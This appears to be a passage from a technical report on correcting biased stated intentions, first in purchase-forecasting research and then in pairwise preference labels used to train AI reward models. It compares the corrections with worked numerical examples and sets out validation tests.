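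Suppose M is 20 per cent, U is 80 per cent and D is 0.5. If intenders have a 60 per cent chance of changing and non-intenders 10 per cent, the formula predicts that 16 per cent will buy. If those two probabilities are swapped, it predicts 24 per cent. The difference between the probabilities must be between −1 and 1, so the predicted share of buyers must lie between 12 and 28 per cent.

A forecaster can calculate such a range from the survey alone. Bemmaor found that the actual share of buyers was consistent with the range in several data sets. The exceptions were predictable and included new products and business markets. Bemmaor proposed a modified model for new products.

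Charles Manski had shown in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1990) that, under weaker assumptions, yes-or-no answers put only loose bounds on the share of people who will buy. Suppose people say yes only when they have at least an even chance of buying, and they judge their chances correctly. If 20 per cent say yes, at least half of them will buy, or 10 per cent of the sample. At most, all of them and half of the others will buy, or 60 per cent. Manski's bounds are much wider than Bemmaor's because he assumes nothing about how chances of buying vary across the population. Even so, he found only mixed evidence that real data were consistent with them. One remedy he considered was to ask people for a probability, as Juster had done.

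### Modelling who overstates

All these methods assign the same probability of buying to everyone who gave the same answer. That is enough to plan production, but not to predict which customers will buy. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, found that stated intentions predicted purchases well when combined with other information about the respondents. They concluded that forecasters need a scale for converting stated intentions into true ones.

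The model that Sun and Morwitz published in 2010 provides one. It assumes that respondents sometimes give an answer unrelated to what they intend, perhaps because they aren't making an effort or because the product is fashionable. If that answer is higher than their true intention, they report it. With only two answers, this means that a person says yes with probability p whatever they intend, and otherwise answers truthfully:

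stated share = p + (1 − p) × true share

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (stated share − p) / (1 − p)

In the late-1988 car survey, 9.87 per cent of households said they would buy within a year, and Sun and Morwitz estimated an average p of 4.78 per cent. The formula gives a true share of 5.3 per cent, close to the 5.01 per cent who bought, but this is a weak test because p was estimated from the same households. The late-1989 survey is a better test: 9.54 per cent said they would buy, the formula gives 5.0 per cent, and 5.1 per cent bought. But hardly anything had changed in a year, and multiplying the stated share by the previous year's ratio of purchases to plans would have given 4.8 per cent.

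Using an average p is also an approximation, since p varies between households. The approximation fails for computers. In January 1986, 21.5 per cent of households said they would buy one within a year. Applying the average probabilities to the three possible answers gives an estimate of only 5.2 per cent who truly intended to, yet 12.2 per cent bought. The approximation treats true intentions as if they were purchases, so it doesn't account for people who buy without having intended to.

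Sun and Morwitz's full model has separate equations for intentions and purchases. A household's true intention depends on characteristics such as its income and the age of its car. Its chance of buying depends on the same characteristics and on what has changed since the survey. For example, households that bought a car or moved home after the survey about computers became slightly less likely to buy a computer. Households don't always follow through on their intentions, so the model lets the unobserved influences on intentions and purchases be correlated but not identical.

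The conversion rate for people who say yes then follows from the rules of probability:

chance of buying after saying yes = [p × P(buys) + (1 − p) × P(truly intends and buys)] / P(says yes)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 households truly intend to buy a computer, and that 70 of these and 18 of the other 900 go on to buy one. If p, the share of households without a true intention who still say yes, is 5 per cent, then 145 households say yes and about 71 of them buy, or 49 per cent. In a second group with the same intentions and purchases but a p of 10 per cent, 190 say yes and about 72 of them buy, or 38 per cent. A forecaster who applied an average of the two rates to both groups would predict too few sales in the first group and too many in the second.

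In the surveys, households with more education were less likely to overstate their interest, but that estimate assumes that education affects only overstatement and not real interest. Sun and Morwitz made this assumption because the model needs at least one characteristic that affects one but not the other to separate the two. It is questionable for computers in 1986, which educated people may have wanted more or less than others did. Part of the estimated difference in overstatement could then be a difference in interest. A developer who assumed that text length affects only annotators' bias would run the same risk, since longer answers are sometimes better.

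### How the models did on the next survey

Sun and Morwitz fitted each model to one survey and used it to predict purchases after a second survey about a year later. The table compares their best model with Morrison's model, Bemmaor's model and an individual-level model fitted without purchase records.

| What the household said | Actual buyers | Morrison | Bemmaor | No purchase records | Full model |
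|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will buy a car (95 households) | 42 | 38 | 52 | 47 | 43 |
| Will not buy a car (905) | 9 | 114 | 43 | 16 | 10 |
| Will buy a computer within 6 months (82) | 59 | 50 | 52 | 71 | 61 |
| Will buy a computer in months 7 to 12 (168) | 64 | 59 | 62 | 75 | 65 |
| Will not buy a computer (855) | 13 | 29 | 45 | 19 | 14 |

The full model came closest in every row, but its advantage was smaller in the totals. For computers, Morrison's model predicted 138 buyers and the full model 140; the actual number was 136. Morrison's total was close only because two errors offset each other: it predicted too few buyers among households that planned to buy and too many among the rest.

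The previous sample's purchase rate predicts the totals better than any model in the table, without using the households' answers. Applied to the new households, it gives 50 car buyers, when there were 51, and 135 computer buyers. The full model is still useful because it predicts which households will buy, which a single purchase rate can't do.

The comparison also puts the older models at a disadvantage. Morrison's model predicted 152 car buyers, although only 95 households had said they would buy. If its constant bias had been set so that predictions matched purchases in the first survey, the total should have been near 50. Sun and Morwitz also did not include the most obvious competitor, the previous survey's conversion rate for each answer. Since little changed between the car surveys, that rate might have predicted purchases nearly as well as their model.

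Adding purchase data and allowing for overstatement improved the fit most. The evidence for modelling changes over time is weaker. Only two recorded circumstances changed enough to matter, both in the computer sample. In the published figures for that sample, the version without these changes has a better log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, than the full version. That shouldn't happen, because adding a parameter can't make a model's best fit worse.

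Sun and Morwitz also tested a version of their model that did not use purchase records. They assumed that the same characteristics drive intentions and purchases in the same way, and that the correlation between the two is 0.53, the average in an earlier meta-analysis. This version predicted 44 car buyers among the 95 households with a plan, almost as accurate as the full model. But they reported 0.53 because it predicted best of the four correlations they tried, the others being 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92. A forecaster without purchase records could not have known which to choose. Where records don't exist, Sun and Morwitz recommend a small pilot study or data from a closely related product before relying on assumptions.

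### Comparisons with past sales

Survey-based forecasts are worth paying for only if they improve on what a firm can predict from its own sales figures. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on four data sets. They measured error relative to a forecast that sales will stay the same, so a value of 0.67 means errors were a third smaller than that forecast's. The ranges for wireless services cover forecasts from 2 to 12 months ahead.

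| Method | US cars, 1987–89 | US cars, 1961–65 | French cars, 1978–87 | US wireless, 1993–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating past sales | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| A conversion rate for each answer | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59–0.72 |
| One rate for intenders, one for the rest | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Average intention minus last period's bias (Morrison) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.66–0.82 |
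| Separate chances of changing (Bemmaor) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.71 |
| Average of the four intention forecasts | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Number of forecasts | 3 | 4 | 10 | 48 |

Averaging the intention methods cut errors by about a third, but the practical gain could be small. About a fifth of the French sample bought a car each year, and forecasts of the number of buyers made by extrapolation were off by only 3.3 per cent on average. Averaging the intention methods reduced that error to between 2 and 2.5 per cent.

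Bemmaor's method was the most accurate, or tied for it, in every comparison, and the average of the four methods never beat it. But Armstrong and colleagues had no reason to expect this beforehand, and two of the car comparisons rest on three or four forecasts. A forecaster who doesn't know which method will suit a new product is safer averaging several. In the American data for 1987 to 1989, for example, conversion rates were barely better than extrapolation. Morrison's subtraction nearly halved the error in those data, but it did worst of the four methods with French cars.

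Bemmaor's method did very well here but very badly in Sun and Morwitz's car survey, where it predicted 95 buyers instead of 51. One likely reason is that Armstrong and colleagues used the previous period's conversion rates to set the probabilities of changing, so each forecast started from what intenders and non-intenders had recently done.

The main contrary evidence comes from Lee, Elango and Schnaars, who in 1997 compared buying plans collected by the Conference Board, an American business research group, with sales of cars and houses. They found very little support for using such plans to forecast sales. Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by applying each study's method to the other's data. Extrapolation was still more accurate on all six of the earlier study's sales series, and intentions were still more accurate on Armstrong and colleagues' data, so the difference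 in results must come from the data.

The Conference Board offered only three answers (yes, no and maybe) and surveyed about 3,000 households a month, few of which would buy a car or a house within six months. It also didn't ask the same households later what they had bought, so the sales figures came from trade publications and government statistics. Without matched records, nobody could calculate a conversion rate for each answer, so Armstrong and colleagues could only subtract an average bias. In some months this predicted negative sales, which they replaced with zero.

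The researchers suspect that the type of question or the sampling caused the poor results, but couldn't prove it. Matching sales to the survey respondents can't fully explain why the intention forecasts beat extrapolation. For wireless services, they still did so when tested against sales data from a separate sample of households and from a firm that tracked the market.

These studies support fairly simple corrections fitted to the recorded purchases of the people who answered. They improved forecasts in three car markets and one wireless-services market. The straight-line relationship has held for durable goods but not for packaged goods. Sun and Morwitz's model is the most promising for predicting individuals' behaviour, but the evidence for it comes from one paper on two products. An AI developer should probably start with conversion rates and add a more elaborate model only if it predicts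 behaviour better on responses that weren't used to fit it.

### When the rates change

These corrections all assume that the relationship between answers and behaviour is the same in the calibration sample and the new cases. Using conversion rates assumes this directly. Morrison's method requires a stable bias, and Bemmaor's requires stable chances that people will change their intentions. Sun and Morwitz's model allows conversion rates to vary with a household's circumstances, but the effects of those circumstances must stay constant.

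The conversion rate from stated intentions to purchases can depend on how a firm sells the product. In *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (1986), Infosino surveyed people by post a few weeks before a product went on sale and compared their ratings with what they later bought. The methods of promotion and distribution significantly affected sales. A conversion rate from a heavily promoted launch would therefore overstate sales of a similar product with less promotion, even if people gave the same survey answers. Surveying people can also raise their conversion rate above that of people who were not surveyed.

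Juster pointed out that people with no plan to buy can become more or less likely to buy without changing their answer to a yes-or-no survey. Suppose that 5 per cent of people plan to buy a car and 40 per cent of them do, while 4 per cent of the others buy one. In total, 5.8 per cent of people buy a car. If the economy improves and the rate among the others rises to 6 per cent, the total rises to 7.7 per cent, but the survey still shows 5 per cent planning to buy. Juster thought this helped explain why intention surveys had forecast purchases poorly. Asking people how likely they are to buy can reveal such a change.

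A forecaster has to use purchase rates from other products to predict sales of a new one, and Armstrong and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to new products. The developer of a new version of a chatbot has a similar problem. The developer may have records of how often users who liked the old version's advice still liked it later, but the new version may win approval in a different way. In the *RLHS* shopping experiment, for example, a developer who had calibrated first ratings on the chatbot trained with hindsight would have overestimated later satisfaction with the one trained without it by about a point.

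## Applying the correction to pairwise labels

A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so a developer with records of what some users did later has to use those records to correct the differences. Most of the formulas for this come from marketing and transport research, and nobody appears to have tested them on a reward model.

### Which distortions matter

Exaggerating every difference by the same factor is harmless because a higher β offsets it. Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant loses nothing.

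*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a bias can also vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted choice, as long as it adds the same amount to the scores of both responses. For example, if annotators are more generous to poems than to tax advice, the developer can ignore the difference, provided the annotators are equally generous to both poems in a pair.

Random labelling mistakes mostly increase the amount of data needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels by drawing them at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6 per cent differed from the labels a perfectly consistent annotator would have given. The scaling trend found with perfect labels persisted, though the paper's theory predicts it for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

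Uneven exaggeration is harder to judge. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, training on it yields a better language model than the starting one, even if the gaps between their scores are the wrong size. This guarantee is modest, because a model can improve on its starting point and still give up medical accuracy for better spelling.

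Correction matters most when the distortion comes from a feature that only one response has, such as greater length or flattery. The distortion raises only that response's score, so it can put the worse response ahead.

Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided errors are no worse than even ones, because swapping the two responses in a random half of the records spreads the errors over both sides. This holds for a habit of choosing the left-hand response, as long as annotators saw the responses on random sides. They also apply the argument to an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, but swapping doesn't correct that bias, because it moves with the answer. If GPT-4's answer wins 55 of 100 labels when it should win 44, it still wins 55 after the swap.

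### Why an average bias is not enough

A developer might hope to correct labels with a single published figure for how much people overstate. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, shows why this doesn't work. Economists usually measure hypothetical bias in the average answer, but most modern experiments ask how much some feature changes the answer. To separate the two, write each answer as

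answer = a + b × feature + c × hypothetical + d × (feature × hypothetical)

where "feature" is 1 if the feature is present and "hypothetical" is 1 if nothing is at stake. The real effect of the feature is b, and the hypothetical effect is b + d. The bias in the effect is therefore d, whereas

average bias = c + d × (share of cases with the feature)

We can't calculate d from the average bias alone. Suppose users rate plain answers 3.0 immediately and 3.5 a week later, and flattering answers 4.0 immediately and 3.5 a week later. If half of the answers are flattering, the average rating is 3.5 both times, so the average bias is zero. But users initially rate flattering answers a full point higher than plain ones, and the gap is gone a week later.

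Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both whether the stakes were real and one other feature. In one, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. Playing for imaginary money raised the average share they gave by 9.3 percentage points, but changed the effect of describing the choice as giving instead of taking by −9.5 points. This second estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about −20 to +1. In another experiment, shoppers were 18 points more likely to say they would buy a yogurt than to buy one. The effect of showing the yogurts in a virtual-reality shop differed by only 5 points between the hypothetical and real conditions, which could easily be chance.

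In a vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites, people's stated willingness to be vaccinated correlated strongly with whether they got vaccinated, but an incentive based on donations lowered stated willingness and raised actual vaccination. Labels that correlate well with behaviour can therefore still rank two kinds of response in the wrong order.

Pairwise labels make the problem a little easier, because each label is already about a difference. The developer needs to find pairs in which only one response has the suspect feature, then compare how often that response is preferred in the labels with how often it is preferred in later behaviour. This takes a lot of data. Fitzgerald cites a calculation that if a bias is half as large as the effect it distorts, detecting the bias takes eight times as many observations as detecting the effect. Failing to find a significant bias in a small sample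 is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

### When a tempting feature wins regardless

The model that Sun and Morwitz built for purchase surveys assumes that some people say yes whatever they intend, and it has a natural counterpart for pairs. Suppose that response A has a tempting feature, such as flattery, and response B doesn't. With probability p, the annotator picks A because of the flattery, whatever they would prefer on reflection. Otherwise they pick the response they really prefer. Then

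label share of A = p + (1 − p) × true share of A

true share of A = (label share of A − p) / (1 − p)

If p is 0.2 and A wins 70 per cent of the labels, A's true share is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. A still ranks first, but the best-fitting score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.51. If A wins 55 per cent of the labels, its true share is 0.35/0.8, or 43.75 per cent. The gap changes from +0.20 to −0.25, so the correction reverses the order of the two responses.

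With p at 0.2, a true share of 50 per cent produces a label share of 60 per cent, so a flattering response that wins between 50 and 60 per cent of its labels is the worse one. If A wins only 15 per cent of the labels, the formula gives it a true share below zero, which is impossible. Then p must be smaller than 0.2 for that kind of pair, unless the low share is due to chance.

Labels alone can't show whether A won because people were tempted or because they liked it, but a developer can use later behaviour to separate the two. If flattering responses win 55 per cent of labels but only 44 per cent of choices made after the users have acted on the advice, then p is (0.55 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.2.

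Planted pairs offer another way to estimate p. An editor could pad an answer, so that careful readers should be indifferent between the two versions. If annotators choose the padded version 60 per cent of the time, p for padding is again 0.2. This method is cheap, but an editor's padding may tempt annotators less than a trained chatbot's fluent elaboration.

The closest precedent in machine learning is *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019). Its model, factorBT, accounts for factors that sway crowdworkers but are irrelevant to the comparison, such as an item's position on the screen. On real data sets, factorBT ranked items more accurately than earlier models. Position is an easier case than length or warmth, though, because it plainly has nothing to do with quality.

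Estimating each annotator's reliability helps against people who guess, but not against a temptation that affects every annotator equally. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), for example, estimates annotators' competence together with the rewards, but deliberately leaves out task-irrelevant factors such as position.

### Changing the training loss

A developer doesn't need many labels on each pair to use the correction, because it can go into the loss. Let S be the chance of a true preference for A under the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for a pair in which only A has the tempting feature is then

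if the annotator picks A: loss = −log[p + (1 − p) × S]

if the annotator picks B: loss = −log[(1 − p) × (1 − S)]

If both responses have the feature, or neither does, the ordinary loss applies.

When the annotator picks B, the factor (1 − p) only adds a constant, so training changes the scores exactly as it would have without the correction. The annotator chose the plain response in spite of the temptation, and the label keeps its full force. When the annotator picks A, the push on the scores equals the ordinary push multiplied by

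chance that the choice was genuine = (1 − p) × S / [p + (1 − p) × S]

When p is 0.2, this is 0.78 if the model currently gives A a 90 per cent chance of being truly preferred, 0.67 at 50 per cent and 0.44 at 20 per cent. A win for a flattering response therefore counts least when the model has learned from similar pairs that the response is poor.

The formula assumes that flattery either decides a label or has no effect on it. A developer could instead assume that flattery adds a fixed amount to A's score in the annotator's mind. The two versions differ most when the flattering response is terrible. If only 5 per cent of people truly prefer A and p is 0.2, the all-or-nothing version predicts that A will win 24 per cent of the labels. A fixed bonus of 0.45 predicts only 8 per cent, though it has the same effect as p when 43.75 per cent of people truly prefer A. The developer could test which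 version fits better by collecting labels on some plainly bad flattering answers.

### Estimating scores from labels and behaviour together

Transport researchers have a more general method that can handle several features at once. They often have both records of how people travel and survey answers about what people would do if services changed. The records are more believable, but they can't cover a train that doesn't exist yet. Cost and travel time also often rise together in these records, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, estimated one model from both sources. They found that commuters' stated intentions had predictive validity once the model corrected for the biases and errors in them.

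The method carries over because ordinary reward-model training is already a choice model of the same type. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as a binary logit, the economist's standard model for a choice between two options. For AI responses, the joint model could be

P(behaviour favours A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(label favours A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × [(r_A − r_B) + w × (f_A − f_B)]))

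The scores r are the same in both lines. The number f measures a suspect feature, such as length, and w is the extra weight that annotators give it. The scale factor μ sets how sharply labels respond to differences in value, relative to how sharply behaviour does. Training adjusts the scores, w and μ to maximise the joint probability of the labels and the behaviour. The developer then uses only r to score new responses. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* similarly forecasts travel with only the behavioural part of its model, plus a term for the new service.

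If we left out the scale factor μ, we would mistake noise for distortion. A user's later choice depends on many things besides the response, such as whether the user was in a hurry, so behaviour may respond only half as sharply as labels to every difference in quality. All the label weights would then be twice the behaviour weights, even if the annotators were right about everything. Whitehead and Lew (2016), in *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation of Revealed and Stated Preference Discrete Choice Data*, call it naïve to stack two data sources without a scale factor. They cite Swait and Louviere (1993), who explained that noisier data produce proportionately smaller weights. The survey answers are usually the noisier source in travel and recreation research, but with AI labels the behaviour could easily be noisier.

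The Swait-Louviere test checks whether two sources can share the same weights. The researcher fits each source separately, then fits both with the same weights and one scale factor, and checks whether the shared version fits significantly worse. SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo* says that users can't combine the data if the result is significant. That is stricter than necessary, because some terms can differ between the sources while the rest are shared. Morikawa and colleagues used this approach, and w does the same for the suspect feature. Real data can fail the test, however. Whitehead and Lew report that an analysis of moose hunters' choices rejected equal weights.

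A joint model's estimate can also end up close to the less trustworthy data, as it did in Morikawa and colleagues' rail study. A rail operator whose high-grade trains were always fully booked wanted to know how many travellers would switch from buses and cars if it ran more of them. The researchers estimated that an hour of travel time was worth about 1,500 yen to a business traveller based on actual journeys, about 400 based on survey answers and about 560 using the joint model. The joint figure is much closer to the survey's, even though the journeys were the more trustworthy source. The data contained 434 stated choices and 255 actual ones, and the estimates for travel time were imprecise in both.

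An AI developer might have fifty labels for every record of behaviour, so the labels could dominate the shared scores far more. Whitehead and Lew mention a common recommendation to use equal numbers of observations from each source. A developer could get a similar balance by giving each behavioural record more weight. Repeated choices by one person also carry less information than the same number of choices by different people. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) point out in *Combining RP and SP data* that the shortcut many researchers use for joint estimation ignores this.

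### An example with substance and style

Suppose a developer rates responses for substance and style and estimates how much each quality affects labels and later behaviour. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weight on substance | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Substance has twice as much weight in the labels as in behaviour, and style has eight times as much weight in the labels as in behaviour. No single scale factor can explain both differences. If annotators judge substance without distortion, the scale factor is 2. Dividing the label weights by 2 gives 0.5 for substance and 0.4 for style, so annotators overstate style fourfold.

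Suppose a response is one unit better than its rival in substance and 1.5 units worse in style. With the label weights, the gap is 1.0 − 1.2, or −0.2, and the response has a 45 per cent chance of winning. With the behaviour weights, the gap is 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35, and the chance rises to 59 per cent, so the correction makes the response with better substance the likely winner.

The claim that annotators overstate style depends entirely on the assumption that they judge substance correctly. If they judged style correctly instead, the scale factor would be 8, and the same figures would show that they understate substance fourfold. The data fit both readings equally well. The 59 per cent would be the same under either, because it comes directly from the behaviour weights, but it holds only if the behaviour is a good measure of value.

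The assumption starts to change the predictions when the developer has labels but no behavioural data for some quality. Suppose tone has a weight of 0.6 in the labels, annotators don't distort that weight, and the better-argued response is two units worse in tone. With a scale factor of 2, the corrected weight on tone is 0.3 and the response has a 44 per cent chance of winning. With a scale factor of 8, the weight is 0.075 and the chance is 55 per cent. The developer therefore needs at least one quality that it can trust annotators to judge fairly. Whether a program runs is a good candidate, since annotators can test it.

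### Giving less weight to suspect labels

Horter and colleagues correct labels without any behavioural data, by having a language model look for signs of cognitive bias. The method alters the rationality parameter, a number that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula and that developers normally fix at 1. At zero, the annotator chooses at random. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate value for each label:

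rationality = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (threshold − bias score)))

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−rationality × (r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

The bias score, from 0 to 1, is the judge's estimate that the chosen response reflects a bias. The larger experiment used a steepness of 30 and a threshold of 0.4, so rationality drops sharply around the threshold, from 0.95 at a bias score of 0.3 to 0.5 at 0.4 and 0.05 at 0.5.

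The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. One had 205 questions and the other about 29,000. For each question, they paired the correct answer with the answer a biased person would give. They then simulated human annotators by creating three labels that preferred the biased answer and one that preferred the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, and counted how often the language model chose the correct answer.

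Before this training, the language model was right 42.4 per cent of the time on the larger set. The table shows the results afterwards for different mixtures of labels.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct with rationality fixed at 1 | Correct with variable rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values and random values did no better than a fixed value of 1. On the smaller set, the method got 49.2 per cent of answers right, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for fixed values. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, but this could be chance because the test had only 21 questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed.

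The method recovers the correct preference from the annotators who did not fall for the bias, so it cannot work if all of them did. If a pair has one correct label with a rationality of 0.95 and three biased labels with a rationality of 0.05, the best-fitting gap is about 2.5 in favour of the correct answer. If all four have a rationality of 1, the gap is 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. Lowering the rationality of every label on a pair can make the error larger, because the formula then treats the annotators as noisier and infers a larger gap from the same agreement. If 75 of 100 labels favour the worse response, lowering the rationality from 1 to 0.5 raises the best-fitting gap in its favour from 1.1 to 2.2.

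An experiment by Horter and colleagues fits this explanation. When the bias score depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, not on which answer the annotator chose, 9.4 per cent of answers were correct, no better than with a fixed value.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed value. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 annotated examples for each type of bias to detect and reverse verdicts that were systematically the wrong way round.

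Each pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that could find the biased answer had also found the correct one. The developer could have trained on the judge's choices and ignored the simulated people, but Horter and colleagues didn't include that comparison. The method is untested for flattery or length, where neither response is simply the biased one. A judge that is also biased toward long, agreeable answers would rate as reliable the labels that most need correcting.

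### Penalties, soft labels and margins

Developers already have simpler ways to deal with length and style. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a length penalty during training, a minimum gap between the two scores, subtraction of the running average score, and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Subtracting an average can't correct a preference for length, because it lowers both scores in a pair equally.

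A length penalty does change the ranking, but the developer has to choose its size. A developer who removes the whole effect of length assumes that length never helps. In the example with substance and style, the weight on style estimated from behaviour was 0.1. A response that is 0.2 units worse in substance and 1.5 units better in style than another should therefore score 0.05 higher. If a penalty cut the weight on style to zero, that response would score 0.1 lower instead. The developer can use behavioural data to estimate how much of the effect to keep.

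Soft labels, which divide a label between the two responses, can imitate the overreporting correction in ordinary training software. If the flattering response, A, wins 55 per cent of the labels but its true share is 43.75 per cent, the developer can give A 0.795 of each label it wins, give B the rest, and leave B's own wins whole. A's total is then 0.795 × 55, or about 43.75 per cent. The right fraction depends on how often A wins. If A wins 70 per cent of the labels, it is 0.893, so using the same fraction for every pair would over-correct some pairs and under-correct others.

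Margins usually require a larger gap when the annotator expressed a stronger preference. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) adapts the margin for subjective tasks such as role-playing dialogue, where labels are noisy. A margin that depends only on the strength of the preference doesn't remove a bias towards a feature, and it makes the bias worse if annotators strongly prefer flattering answers. A margin can also depend on the feature itself. The developer would require a larger gap when an annotator chose the plain response over the flattering one, and a smaller gap in the opposite case. This has the same purpose as the term w in the joint model, but the developer sets its size by hand.

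*Patterning in Practice* (2026) presents an alternative that assigns a weight to every training pair. The method estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the reward model's errors on different parts of the RM-Bench benchmark, then calculates weights intended to produce the desired change and retrains the model with them. The surface cues it aims to remove predict the chosen response in the training data, so checking the model against more labels from the same source wouldn't expose its reliance on them. The method needs no behavioural records, but what counts as a bias then depends on the benchmark.

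| Method | What the developer must supply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length or style penalty | The size of the penalty | Removing real merit along with the bias |
| Soft labels | How to divide each kind of label | Using one figure for pairs that need different ones |
| Margin based on the feature | The size of the bias | Guessing it wrongly |
| Variable rationality | A judge that recognises the bias | A judge with the same bias, or no unbiased labels to recover |
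| Overreporting correction | p for each tempting feature | Treating real liking as temptation |
| Joint estimation | Behaviour for some of the pairs | Labels swamping the behaviour |

### The steps in order

Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled pairs for a chatbot that gives personal advice. The developer has already decided that the labels should predict which answer users prefer after acting on the advice, and has removed labels that failed a retest. The numbers are again invented.

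1. Measure the suspect features of every response, such as its word count, its formatting and whether it flatters the user. Record the difference between the two responses in each pair.

2. Choose which pairs to follow up. If the flattering answer is also the more accurate one in nearly every pair, no amount of data will separate the two qualities, so include plenty of pairs in which they conflict. Keep a record of how much more often these pairs entered the sample, and give them correspondingly less weight when estimating averages. Morikawa and colleagues had to make a similar adjustment because they had sampled rail, bus and car passengers separately.

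3. Collect the later preferences, say for 2,500 pairs, and set 500 aside before fitting anything.

4. Compare labels with later preferences. Among the other 2,000 pairs, suppose that 1,000 contain one flattering answer, and that it wins 55 per cent of the labels and 44 per cent of the later preferences. The estimate of p is 0.2, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.15 to 0.24 if the label share is exact. With only 100 such pairs, the range would run from 0.03 to 0.32.

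5. Use the pairs that don't differ in flattery to estimate the scale factor. If the labels respond twice as sharply as later preferences to differences in accuracy, which annotators could check, the scale factor is 2.

6. Train the reward model on all the labels with the changed loss, multiplying the score gap by the scale factor. Train it on the later preferences with the ordinary loss. Both losses adjust the same scores.

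7. Pass only those scores to the last stage of training, without the allowance for flattery. A flattering answer should get no credit for having tempted annotators.

In step 6, the 2,000 later preferences make up 2 per cent of the training examples. Counting each one ten times would raise their share to about 17 per cent, but a large reward model might memorise them. With so little behavioural data, a sequential method that Morikawa and colleagues describe is probably safer. They first estimate a model from the stated choices alone, then put its predictions into the behavioural model as a single variable, alongside any terms that need correcting.

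For a reward model, this means training on labels as usual, freezing the result and using the behavioural records to fit only two or three numbers. In the example with substance and style, the outcome would be

corrected score = 0.5 × label score − 0.3 × style

The label score gives substance a weight of 1.0 and style 0.8, so the corrected score gives them 0.5 and 0.1, which match the weights in the behaviour. A few thousand records are enough to estimate two numbers with reasonable precision. But the correction can remove only the biases that the developer thought to include.

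Some behaviour concerns a single response, such as whether a programmer kept an edit. The developer can model the chance that the programmer keeps the edit as a logistic function of the response's score plus an allowance for the difficulty of the task. Without that allowance, the reward model would learn that responses to easy requests are better. Randomly choosing which response to show for similar requests makes the allowance easier to estimate.

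The pairs with behavioural data may also be unrepresentative, because users who answer a follow-up a week later probably care more about the outcome than those who don't. If the developer knows how the response rate varies with the type of request, it can give more weight to answers from types with low response rates. For a type with no follow-up answers, such as medical questions from users who never return, the developer can only use the correction from similar requests or leave the labels as they are.

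A developer without behavioural data can still identify which rankings the correction might reverse. A tempting response that wins a share s of the labels keeps its lead after correction as long as p is below 2s − 1. This threshold is 0.1 for a response that wins 55 per cent of the labels and 0.4 for one that wins 70 per cent. If planted pairs suggest that p is between 0.1 and 0.3, wins above 65 per cent would survive the correction, and the developer can spend its follow-up budget on flattering responses that won between 55 and 65 per cent.

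## Checking the corrected reward model

A correction usually fits the records the developer used to estimate it. The developer also needs to know whether it works for other users, on other subjects and months later, and whether people do better with a chatbot trained on the corrected scores. The table lists four tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What the developer keeps out of the fitting | Result that counts against the correction |
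|---|---|---|
| New people | All records from a random fifth of users | It predicts later behaviour no better than the uncorrected scores do after rescaling |
| New kinds of prompt | Every record on certain subjects | The improvement disappears or reverses on those subjects |
| Later period | Everything after a certain date, including newer models' responses | The old correction now predicts worse than no correction |
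| Randomised trial | Nothing; each user gets a chatbot trained on one set of scores or the other | Users of the corrected version do no better on the chosen behaviour, or do worse on a second measure |

### Predicting behaviour from unseen records

For the first test, the developer should split the data by person instead of by pair. If someone who likes short answers has records in both parts, the correction may do well only because it has learned that person's taste.

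For a fair comparison with the corrected model, the developer should also fit a single scale factor to the uncorrected model's scores, because shrinking all the scores can improve the predictions without changing any ranking.

The usual training loss is a good measure of how well each model predicts. Suppose users later prefer the flattering answer in 44 of 100 pairs. A model that gave that answer a 55 per cent chance each time has an average loss of 0.710, and one that gave it 44 per cent has a loss of 0.686. The first model does worse than one that always predicts 50 per cent, which has a loss of 0.693.

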